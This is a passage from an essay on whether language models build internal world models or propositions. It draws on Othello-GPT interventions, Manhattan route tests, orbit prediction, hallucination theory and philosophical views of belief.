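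As the paper's title admits, nobody knows why this happens. The researchers tested four natural explanations and rejected each one:

- The route questions might have forced the network to learn the layout, but it also appeared without them.
- The network might have had no room for a list. But when the researchers froze the points' vectors at random values in small networks, the same networks could still memorise all the links.
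- A list might be harder for training to find. In small graphs, however, a list could form within two training steps, while the layout took about 100.
- The layout might be more compact. For graphs with few links per point, such as these, a list is at most about twice as complex.

They suspect that transformers end up with a mixture of list and layout, but don't say what determines the balance. A later paper, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, suggests one benefit of such storage. It shows that when related subjects have related vectors, the length of the vectors and the number of weights in the layers need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. Going from a thousand subjects to a million would roughly double both.

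The experiments used made-up symbols, a few kinds of graph and networks much smaller than commercial ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that extending the result to ordinary language is far from simple, because writers state relationships in many ways and tokenizers split names into several tokens. If something similar happens with ordinary language, a network could learn "Lyon is south of Paris" and "Marseille is south of Lyon" as separate facts and still arrange the cities in a line, as GPT-3.5 may have done with the unnamed cities. Editing could also be harder, since changing one link might move points that were not part of the edit.

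## Are internal maps used to produce answers?

A network could arrange cities in a line internally but not use that arrangement to answer questions about them. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the arrangement and check whether the answers change to match. The most thorough experiments of this kind involve a board game.

### The Othello board

Two people play Othello on a 64-square board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't record which player holds each square.

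In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre, and the researchers gave it no information about the rules or the layout of the board. They trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship version and 0.01% of the time for the random-move version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

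Memorised games can't explain this. When the researchers trained another version without the games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. More flexible probes, with one hidden layer, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. The flexible probes' accuracy therefore depended partly on what the network had learned in training.

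To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's readout changed for one square. Suppose it is Black's turn, and in row 4, B4 and F4 are empty, C4 and D4 are white, and E4 is black. Black can play B4 because this traps the two white discs. If E4 turns white, B4 is no longer legal along that row. If D4 turns black, B4 stays legal because it still traps C4. So if the network uses its internal board, the two changes should affect its predictions differently.

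The researchers tried 1,000 changes that led to positions players could reach and 1,000 that led to positions no legal game could reach. They compared the legal moves on each altered board with the same number of the network's top predictions, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones. Without the intervention, the average would have been about 2.6. The unreachable positions are especially informative because no training game could have shown which moves follow from them.

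This is good evidence that the network exploits its internal board. The altered network predicts moves that are legal on the altered board, some of which are illegal in the actual game. Its success therefore depends on how well its internal board matches the real one.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes' failure was puzzling, because they work well for many other properties. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), so any disc that isn't flipped changes category each turn.

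The two descriptions carry the same information once we know whose turn it is. Write +1 for "mine", for a black disc and for Black's turn, and −1 for "yours", for a white disc and for White's turn. Then

colour = owner × turn

For example, the colour of a disc that is "mine" on White's turn is (+1) × (−1) = −1, or white. No weighted sum of two numbers equals their product for all four combinations of +1 and −1, so a linear probe can't compute the colour from the owner and the turn. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of colours, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

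Changing a square also became simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream resulted in 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without any intervention. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors.

The 64 readings look like a list of propositions, such as "C4 is mine" and "D4 is yours". Each has a clear content and helps determine the predicted moves, and researchers can change one without changing the others. This is close to the propositional modularity that Ramsey, Stich and Garon could not find in Network A. But the readings also match the arrangement of discs on the board, and the network has to combine readings along a line to work out which moves are legal. Like the store of 100 latitudes, Othello-GPT seems to have both propositions and a structural model. The information that C4 lies between B4 and D4 could be in the weights that process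 the readings, rather than in the readings themselves.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT seems to work out the board differently from a person. A preliminary analysis from 2024, which Beckmann and Queloz discuss, found that the network relies on many rules that each apply to a small part of the board. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This rule applies only to that row, and it is sometimes wrong, so later layers have to correct it.

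Other neurons detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. The analysis found neurons in three of the layers that reliably detect about three-quarters of the 1,036 such patterns. Some neurons mainly track how far the game has progressed. This helps with prediction because, for example, corner squares are rarely legal early on.

The network may also sometimes predict moves without using its internal board. Nanda and colleagues checked which layer first contained the complete board and which first contained the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often towards the end. The network may have an easier method by then, because few squares are empty and many of those are legal. But it still used the board late in the game. Changing a square on the internal board at that stage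 changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors.

Local rules suit a transformer's architecture. A person following a game updates the board after every move, which can take 60 steps in sequence, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. If it completes its board for one move in layer 6, the earlier layers can't use that board when they process the next move. The network therefore has to reconstruct the position from the list of moves, running many calculations in parallel. Even an ordinary program that loops over the squares would look like a series of local checks to someone who could see only the processor's operations.

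These rules amount to a structural model if they compute the state of the board and later layers use it to find legal moves. The same goes for rules that infer latitudes from word patterns. Rules that predict the next move directly from the list of earlier moves are a rival explanation, and Othello-GPT may use some of those too.

Some researchers would still not call this a world model. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* cites several definitions that require a world model to be abstract or compressed, rather than a large set of statistical associations. A separate rule for each row isn't very compressed. The dispute is partly about words, but it has a practical side. Someone who understands how trapping works could play on a larger board straight away, whereas a rule about A4, B4 and C4 wouldn't help with a row the network had never seen.

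### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A network can have an internal state that matches the current location on a route and still not treat that location consistently. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed this with routes through Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The researchers trained separate transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes with the street lengths randomly varied, and on random routes. The turn to which each network gave the highest probability was almost always legal.

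Legal moves are weak evidence of an internal map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect 4, but with 1,000 rows and played until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it stores nothing about the board.

They therefore proposed two stricter tests. In both, a network "accepts" a sequence of turns if it gives each turn a probability above 1%.

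- **Compression.** Two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Any turns that are possible after one are possible after the other, so the network should accept the same continuations. The score is the proportion of pairs for which it does.
- **Distinction.** Two routes leave the driver at different intersections or with different destinations. Some continuations are possible after one but not the other. Recall measures how many of these differences the network captures, and precision measures how many of the differences in its output are real.

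Vafa and colleagues also introduced detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the network's turn with another legal one chosen at random. A driver with a map could plan a new route from the new location. The last three columns show how often the network still gave a valid route to the destination.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% chance | 10% chance |
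|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with varied lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The probes identified the right intersection more than 90% of the time, but the networks trained on shortest routes rarely responded the same way to two routes ending at the same intersection. Something about the route besides its endpoint also affected their next moves.

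The low recall is weaker evidence against an internal map than the poor compression. A network with a perfect map that predicted only shortest routes would also have low recall, because it would give almost no probability to most legal turns, which lead away from the destination. But it would score well on compression, because the shortest way onward doesn't depend on how the driver arrived.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Even for the network trained on random routes, the drawing included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors couldn't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the drawing came out much closer to Manhattan.

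But this network coped well with detours. With a 75% chance of a detour at each step, it still reached the destination on 74% of trips, while the other two never did. It had learned from random routes, which pass through places that sensible routes avoid. An incoherent drawing therefore doesn't imply that a network will fail whenever something unexpected happens.

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on compression and distinction and handled unexpected moves, while the version trained on championship games did badly on all three. Whether training produces a usable structure seems to depend on how varied the examples are.

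The network's depth also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the Manhattan experiment with 48 narrower layers instead of 12, keeping the total number of weights about the same. The extra depth improved performance substantially, while extra width made little difference. This would make sense if following a route takes many steps in sequence.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

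Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a network that predicts orbits well has also learned such a law.

They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999. They then gave it a little further training on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. According to Newton, the force between two bodies is

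F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already represented these quantities should need few examples to learn the formula. For our own solar system, the researchers gave it 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

The researchers also trained the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. For one sample of systems, the formula was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance, although under Newton's law halving the distance makes the force four times as strong. The search found a different formula for each of four other samples, and none was close to the true one. When the researchers gave a comparison system the true masses, velocities and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law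 every time.

One objection is that the orbits may contain too little information about the planets' masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, yet the force on it is proportional to that mass. The planet also pulls its sun slightly, but the researchers rounded positions to steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 times that distance. The network may therefore have had little need to infer the planets' masses and little data to infer them from.

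This objection is a weaker explanation for the poor results for our solar system. A planet's mass stays constant along its orbit, so a few true forces would be enough to fix the scale. The rest would depend on distance and direction, which can be calculated from the positions in the input.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) addresses why the network failed, and argues that a transformer's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others, influence which world model it learns. It describes the earlier finding as gravitational forces failing to emerge in the network's internal representations. But Vafa and colleagues tested what the network learned from further training, and didn't look for forces inside it. These can differ because a network could represent something that brief further training doesn't use. Vafa and colleagues also mention a 2023 study in which a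 different type of network did recover the law of gravity from orbits, after researchers built Newton's laws of motion into its design.

A network that fails to learn Newton's law could still have some other structural model. On Andreas's scale, a network that represented each orbit as an ellipse, as Kepler did, would have something like an orrery. It could predict where Mars will be next month but not what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

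### A board for one task only

The same researchers applied their method to Othello. They gave every board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on a few examples. If the network learned in terms of the board, it should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position. A transformer did this about 70% of the time, whether or not it had trained on Othello first. Earlier training on the game made it worse at separating different positions.

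Networks may group together board positions that have the same legal moves. In a test of this idea, networks trained to output the board often made mistakes, but the mistakes tended to leave the set of legal moves unchanged.

This seems to conflict with the interventions on Othello-GPT, but both results could be right. Othello-GPT uses its board to predict moves, and a network may not be able to use the same structure for another task. Vafa and colleagues report that their networks' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Othello-GPT, so those networks may also have had less accurate boards.

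A map that a network could use for only one kind of question would be fairly limited knowledge. For example, a network might compare latitudes to place Lyon north of Marseille but be unable to use those latitudes to work out which city has longer days in June, even though a person would use them for both.

### Moving a city

For real places, the closest counterpart to changing a square is an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They moved cities away from their true coordinates inside two language models, and the models became much worse at naming the cities' countries. So the coordinates, or something that changed with them, affect the answers.

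If a network uses an internal map to answer questions, moving a city on that map should change the answers in predictable ways as well as lower accuracy. Moving Lyon ten degrees south would put it in Algeria, so a network that works out the country from the position should answer "Algeria". If the shift has only disrupted the activations, the answer could be any country, or none. The network's answers should also put the moved city closer to Algiers than to Paris. The Othello experiments were convincing because researchers compared the network's predictions with the full set of legal moves on the altered board, which is a much finer test than average accuracy on country names.

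Dates allow a similar test. If a researcher shifted a network's internal release date for a song from 1965 to 1985, a network that used a timeline should place the release after the first moon landing and before the fall of the Berlin Wall, and still name the same singer. The test might fail, because Llama 3.1 8B represents the months in a circle but doesn't use that circle to add months.

### Different mechanisms in parallel

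Beckmann and Queloz try to accommodate both the successes and the failures. They argue that understanding consists in seeing connections, and they divide it into three tiers.

1. **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of one thing, as Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
2. **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts in ways that match the facts. It can be static, as with the link between Michael Jordan and basketball, or dynamic, as with the board that Othello-GPT updates during a game.
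3. **Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule. Their main example is the small network that learned clock arithmetic by rotation. It memorised its examples first, and began to answer new sums correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The second tier includes both single links between concepts and an entire board, so a network could reach it by representing propositions, a structural model or some of each.

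Beckmann and Queloz also argue that language models reach answers differently from people. A network typically runs several distinct mechanisms at once and combines the results. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude estimates that the total is around 92, separately computes that the last digit is 5, and combines these to get 95. Beckmann and Queloz see the same pattern in factual recall, where contributions from the subject and the relation add up.

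A network can also have a sound method that other mechanisms override. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, alongside mechanisms that respond to whether the conclusion is plausible. As a result, the network is less likely to accept a valid argument concluding that apples are institutions than an equally valid one concluding that apples are fruit.

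People have limited working memory, so they need a few simple principles. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a network can run thousands of rules of thumb at once, and they conclude that simplicity may not be necessary for every kind of understanding. But the Manhattan results suggest that rules that handle the usual routes almost perfectly can fail badly after a few unexpected turns, whereas a driver with one accurate map can cope with unplanned detours.

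Parallel mechanisms also make interventions harder to interpret. If a researcher moves Lyon south and the answer stays the same, other mechanisms may have outweighed the map. She would learn more by measuring how the probability of "yes" changes.

### From small networks to current systems

The clearest results come from networks trained on a single subject. Othello-GPT had about 25 million weights and was trained on 20 million games in which the moves exactly determined every board position. A general-purpose language model has far more weights, but it has to learn geography from scattered and sometimes inaccurate remarks. The extra weights could store a better map, but they could also store so many separate facts that the model doesn't need one.

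There is some evidence that the Othello result doesn't depend on one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the board layout, and that the features they learned were very similar. But like the original network, these models were trained on lists of moves, so the experiment extends the finding to other designs but not to models trained on ordinary text.

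Vafa and colleagues tested eight general-purpose language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" and "Bob is in seat 2 and Cal is in seat 3" imply the same arrangement, so a system should accept the same further statements after either one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique solution but scored 0.21 on compression, which measures this consistency. The best of the eight, a version of Qwen with 110 billion weights, scored 0.53. The test is strict, since one inconsistent verdict fails a pair, and all eight systems date from 2024 or earlier. The results still show that a general-purpose system can solve every puzzle with a unique solution without treating equivalent situations alike.

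Interventions on more recent commercial systems have mostly replaced single concepts, such as Texas with California or "Soccer" with "Rugby" in two Claude models. These systems evidently use such concepts, but neither experiment moved an item within a larger layout and checked its relations to the other items, as researchers did with the squares of the Othello board.

Results about the limits of small networks may apply least well to systems that write out their reasoning. Othello-GPT had to reconstruct the board within eight layers. A system that can write between moves could record the board after each move and read it back before the next, so it wouldn't need to do the whole calculation in a single pass.

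## Could a system answer correctly without either?

The phrase counter answered the question about Lyon correctly without a stored statement or a map. Some critics think language models have more in common with it than the Othello experiments suggest. In a 2025 conversation with Richard Dawkins, the psychologist Steven Pinker said that language models often produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, because the networks blend things that tend to occur together in their training text. He said "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition", such as that the capital of France is Paris.

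Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, turns this remark into an argument:

1. To produce only true statements, a system has to represent truth.
2. What is true or false is a proposition, so the system also has to represent propositions.
3. Language models represent meaning at the level of tokens and have no adequate representation of propositions.

He calls this the truth representation problem and thinks it is the main cause of hallucination. He distinguishes it from the truth source problem, which is that training texts, prompts and search results contain falsehoods. A network trained only on true sentences could still combine familiar words into a false one.

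The program that uses a map seems to be a counterexample to the first step. If its latitudes are accurate, all its answers are true, but no part of it represents truth. Mácha could reply that the latitudes are accurate or inaccurate. He accepts that map-like representations can be true or false, though he sets them aside because language models mainly process text. But if latitudes are enough, a language model could avoid some hallucinations by using a map.

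Mácha's definition of a proposition is also demanding. It has to be a discrete unit that can combine with others, has a truth value or a probability, and is tied to the facts, for example through a curated database. Engineers must also be able to find it and change it independently. This is close to the propositional modularity that Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought beliefs required. Mácha objects to how networks store propositions, but he accepts that they represent some in a form spread over many vectors, so his claim is weaker than Pinker's "nothing".

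### Guessing a birthday

If this form of storage is the main cause of hallucination, a system with a separate entry for each proposition should largely avoid hallucinating. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

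Their explanation begins with pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a network learns to predict text. They compare producing statements with the easier task of sorting them into valid ones and errors. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the network gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on a mixture that is half valid statements and half errors, and prove that

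error rate when producing statements ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the network gives to the statements it classifies as valid and how often those statements occur. They argue this gap is small after pretraining.

Suppose a network has learned nothing about when 1,000 people were born. There are 365,000 possible statements about their birthdays, of which 1,000 are true, and the network gives each the same probability. That probability, 1/365,000, is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the network counts every statement as an error. It is therefore wrong about half of the mixture, and δ is 0 because it counts nothing as valid. The formula gives an error rate of at least

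2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%

which is what we would expect from someone picking dates at random.

Networks learn some birthdays, but if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained network to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and it doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time. Kalai and Vempala had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that hallucinations about such arbitrary facts have nothing to do with the transformer architecture. Storing each proposition separately wouldn't help with a birthday that no text mentions.

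Mácha could respond that a list at least makes it easy to notice a missing entry and say "I don't know". This is consistent with the proof, because a system that always said "I don't know" would make no errors. Neither would a system that only repeated error-free text, though both would be bad at predicting the full range of what people write. So we still need to know why language models don't admit ignorance more often after post-training, the further training that turns them into assistants.

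Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A network that is 30% sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points if it guesses and none if it admits uncertainty, so it should always guess. In a talk on this work, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala proposes subtracting points for errors. If an error costs *c* points, a network that is right with probability *p* can expect

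*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

points from guessing. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, the network should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

Under this account, the network resembles a student who bluffs in an exam. Mácha compares hallucination to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech that is indifferent to the truth. But he thinks a language model is worse off than a bullshitter because it has no concept of truth. These views make different predictions about what is inside the network, since a bluffing student usually has some idea of how unsure she is. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a network's activations helped to predict whether its answers would be accurate. Together with the evidence from truth probes, this suggests that networks often have information they could use to hold back a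 false answer.

Changes in hallucination over time also fit the explanation from grading better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) claims that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its predecessors. Mácha says that no commercial language model encoded separate propositions in its basic weights as of late 2025, so if OpenAI is right, something other than encoding propositions this way must have caused the improvement.

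Kalai and colleagues attribute other errors to a poor model of the domain. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in all ten attempts. A list of the right answers for every word would solve the problem, but a method of counting letters would be much more compact and would also work for new words.

Mácha considers other explanations. One is that systems sometimes pick a less likely token at random, at a rate companies can set. He argues that this randomness is not the main cause, because removing it makes the system rigid and overconfident. Another is a proof that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. The proof constructs questions to defeat any given system, so he thinks it can't explain errors on ordinary questions. His objections are reasonable, but neither applies to the argument about birthdays, which concerns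 ordinary questions and doesn't depend on random token choices.

### Where the middle layers come from

Mácha's best evidence is an experiment in which De Cao and colleagues edited a network. He reports that when they corrected its answer about the capital of Namibia to "Windhoek", it became less likely to give "Moscow" as the capital of Russia. If the network stored its answers as a list, changing one entry would not have affected the other. Mácha concludes that networks don't store each fact in its own place, so correcting one falsehood can create another.

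Mácha uses this against Chalmers, who cites Meng and colleagues' work on stored facts as a step towards finding propositions inside language models. According to Mácha, Chalmers locates propositions in the middle layers, and these layers are "constituted during post-training" by optimisation and editing. They would therefore have all the instability of those methods.

In GPT-2 XL and Othello-GPT, the middle layers acquired their role during pretraining. Meng and colleagues traced facts to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL before they edited anything, and that network had learned only to predict text. Similarly, Othello-GPT formed its internal board while learning only to predict moves. Post-training can still change what the middle layers do.

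Mácha's evidence shows that people can't yet edit facts in a network without causing damage. But as with the edit that moved the Eiffel Tower, some of the damage may come from the editing method rather than from how the network stores facts.

### One vector for each proposition

Mácha's remedy is to represent propositions in the basic layer, where a transformer now has one vector for each token. Ideally, each "atomic" proposition would have its own vector, at right angles to all the others, so that engineers could change one without affecting the rest. He takes the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, in which atomic propositions are independent, meaning that none follows from any other. Mácha presents this as a research programme and doesn't claim to know that it would work.

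Storing each fact as its own direction would require a lot of room. The activations of Tulu-2-13B have 5,120 dimensions, so at most 5,120 directions can be at right angles to one another. Recording which city is further north for every pair among 1,000 cities would take almost 100 times as many. Mácha acknowledges that the number of vectors would far exceed the 50,000 or so that networks use for tokens, but he hopes that a limited set of atomic propositions could support the rest.

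Propositions about each city's latitude, the obvious choice for cities, would not all be independent, because "Lyon is at 45.8 degrees north" rules out "Lyon is at 43.3 degrees north". Wittgenstein noticed this problem with anything that comes in degrees and eventually gave up on atomic propositions. Mácha therefore treats independence as an ideal for engineers, who could accept some dependence between the units they chose. In geography, a lot of dependence would be useful, because a system with fully independent propositions about pairs of cities could contradict itself in ways that a table of latitudes can't.

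Mácha mentions an alternative that avoids this difficulty. In the *Tractatus*, a proposition is a kind of picture whose structure mirrors that of a possible situation. Mácha grants that the statistical patterns in a language model might correspond to the world in a similar, if complicated, way. He leaves this idea for future work, but it would bring his view close to structural accounts of representation.

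Even a complete set of atomic propositions wouldn't end hallucination. Mácha claims only that representing truth is necessary for ending it. The system would still need a reliable source for its propositions and a reason to admit when it had none.

### The principle of charity

Chalmers replies to the objection that language models make too many errors to have beliefs. In a passage Mácha quotes, he says that people also give many wrong answers, and that AI systems are consistently right on many subjects. He adds that training may reward truth, though imperfectly, because human raters favour true answers and a network may need generally true beliefs to predict text well.

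Mácha objects that the most likely words and the true ones can differ. His example is the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, which he says appears in texts much more often than the correction. But a network could represent the truth and still predict that a given writer will repeat the myth.

Mácha's main response draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity. Davidson argued that we can interpret a speaker only if we take most of what she believes to be true and consistent by our own standards. For example, if someone says Lyon is a port on the Mediterranean, we can treat this as a mistake about Lyon because she says many other sensible things about cities and seas. If almost everything she said were false, we would have no reason to think she was talking about Lyon. Mácha thinks language models hallucinate so pervasively that they fail this condition.

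Mácha gives no figure for how often AI systems hallucinate, and the rate depends on the questions. A system may be almost perfect on capitals but almost always wrong about the birthdays of obscure people. A person who had to guess strangers' birthdays would do just as badly, and nobody would conclude that she had no beliefs, though she would normally say that she didn't know. Davidson also required consistency, so GPT-4's conflicting verdicts on equivalent seating arrangements may be better evidence for Mácha's view than false birthdays are.

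Mácha also argues that people make mistakes against a background of beliefs that they can justify, whereas a language model produces true and false statements by the same process. But a shared process doesn't show that the accurate results are accidental, since the same visual system produces both accurate perceptions and optical illusions.

Another problem with using Davidson's principle here is that it concerns what a speaker says and does. A system with no separate entries for propositions could therefore satisfy it if its answers were mostly true and consistent. If a system failed to satisfy it, the cause might not be how the system stored facts.

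### A ball on a box

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L.A. Paul asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten attempts. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it answered incorrectly in eight of ten attempts.

Someone who imagined the objects would answer both questions the same way. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may instead have compared how plausible the phrases were, based on how often their words occur together. This method works for common phrases but is less accurate for rare ones. The test used only two prompts and a system from 2023, but it clearly illustrates how a system might answer correctly without a model of balancing.

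"From Task Structures to World Models: What Do LLMs Know?" argues that people typically have "worldly" knowledge, which comes from using a match between a mental model and the world. It says a language model has at least "instrumental" knowledge, the ability to succeed at a wide range of tasks. To predict text, the model has to work out which task the text sets. For example, "TL;DR" usually signals that a summary comes next. A network could also learn to translate by tracking how phrases in two languages correspond, without representing what the phrases describe.

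In 2026 Paul argued that a language model can have instrumental beliefs that are true and reliably produced, even though it doesn't represent the world as people do. On this account, the model's knowledge consists in reliably using an instrument to succeed at a defined task. Reliabilists would count such beliefs as knowledge, so the account allows a system to know things without a world model.

How much the phrase counter knows depends on how we define the task. It might be reliable enough to have instrumental knowledge that Lyon is north of Marseille if the task is to compare well-known French cities in ordinary wording, but probably not if the task includes Rome and New York City, or unusual wording. To support a claim of instrumental knowledge, researchers should therefore fix the task in advance and test the whole range of questions it covers.

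Others object to calling this knowledge. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, point out that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic. People use these tools to find things out, but it is the people who have the knowledge. *Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly distinguishes a language model knowing something from a user learning it by consulting the model. The user can learn from information stored in the network even if no state inside the network is knowledge.

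Goddu and colleagues also argue that prediction doesn't lead to an understanding of causes. Suppose someone repeatedly sees coloured lights on her wall in the order green, yellow, red. She can predict that green comes next after red without realising that a traffic light outside produces the colours, or that they would stop if somebody switched it off. In their view, people learn about causes by acting, and language models don't act. The network that predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity is an example of prediction without understanding, though it doesn't show that prediction could never lead to understanding.

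Their objection about tools would apply even if a language model contained an excellent map of France, since a paper map is a tool too. So the objection challenges the claim that the network knows things, but it doesn't explain how the network gets its answers.

### What if there is a world model?

Paul's 2026 argument assumes, rather than shows, that language models lack world models. Marcus states the same view as fact, saying that language models extract correlations between pieces of language and that this explains many of their failures. But training a network to find correlations doesn't determine what it develops to find them. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* compares calling a language model a pattern matcher to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the river's course.

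The assumption would be hard to test for a language model as a whole. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says there is no standard method for finding out whether one has a world model. The term is often vague, and experiments that separate a world model from shallow rules of thumb are difficult to design.

The assumption is false for at least one small network. Othello-GPT's predictions change to match when researchers edit its internal board, so its success depends partly on worldly content, as Yildirim and Paul define it. They accept this but doubt that the result will extend easily to ordinary language, because texts describe most of the world sparsely and without a fixed token for each of its parts. They also note that in the study of colour words, the correlation between the networks' activations and perceived colours was only about 0.2, even though colours have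 a simple structure and people often write about them.

They therefore expect language models to learn partial world models, and think this could be a sensible use of resources. A detailed simulation of falling objects might require as much computation as the language model itself, while a rough one is good enough for most questions.

If language models do contain partial world models, Paul could no longer say that everything they know is merely instrumental. Paul's distinction could still be useful, but we would have to apply it to one kind of question at a time. A network might use a map to compare latitudes and word associations to compare balls and boxes. It might also contain a structure that it doesn't use for the question at hand. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds months without using its circle of months. In each case, reliable answers would be evidence of instrumental knowledge but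 would not establish that the network had used a world model.

Researchers can combine two tests to find out which kind of knowledge an answer depends on. They can rephrase the question with rarer words, as Yildirim and Paul did, and they can change the proposed internal model to see whether the answers change to match. A network that passed only the first test might have learned word associations that also cover unusual phrases.

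### What does Karl believe?

Interpretationists think that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of it. In 1974 David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. As Chalmers explains, Davidson set a similar problem but allowed the interpreter to use only Karl's behaviour.

On Davidson's version, it doesn't matter whether a system uses a list, a map or a phrase counter, as long as its behaviour is the same in all circumstances. Lewis's interpreter can look inside, so the format could help her choose between interpretations. But neither version requires beliefs to be separate items in the system. An interpretationist would look for a stable pattern of behaviour across many situations. For example, a system that believes Lyon is north of Marseille should also choose a northbound train when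 a user in Marseille asks it to book a trip to Lyon, however the user words the request.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models already meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representation. The models' internal states carry information, affect outputs and partly mirror the structure of what they represent. These states can also support reasoning about the world, and training selects them in a way that resembles evolution. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure whether language models have these. Their test is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals, and they find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but inconclusive.

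Even perfectly stable behaviour might fit several interpretations. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract, raises this problem for Chalmers's proposal for thought logging and traces it to Quine and Davidson. It argues that incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may satisfy every constraint equally well. The contents of a thought log would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

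The four cities and their latitudes show how this can happen. One interpreter could take a system to be talking about the cities, and another could take it to be talking about the latitudes. Its sentences would have the same truth values either way, so charity gives no reason to prefer one interpretation. Adding more words doesn't help by itself, because the second interpreter can take "has an airport" to mean *is the latitude of a city with an airport*.

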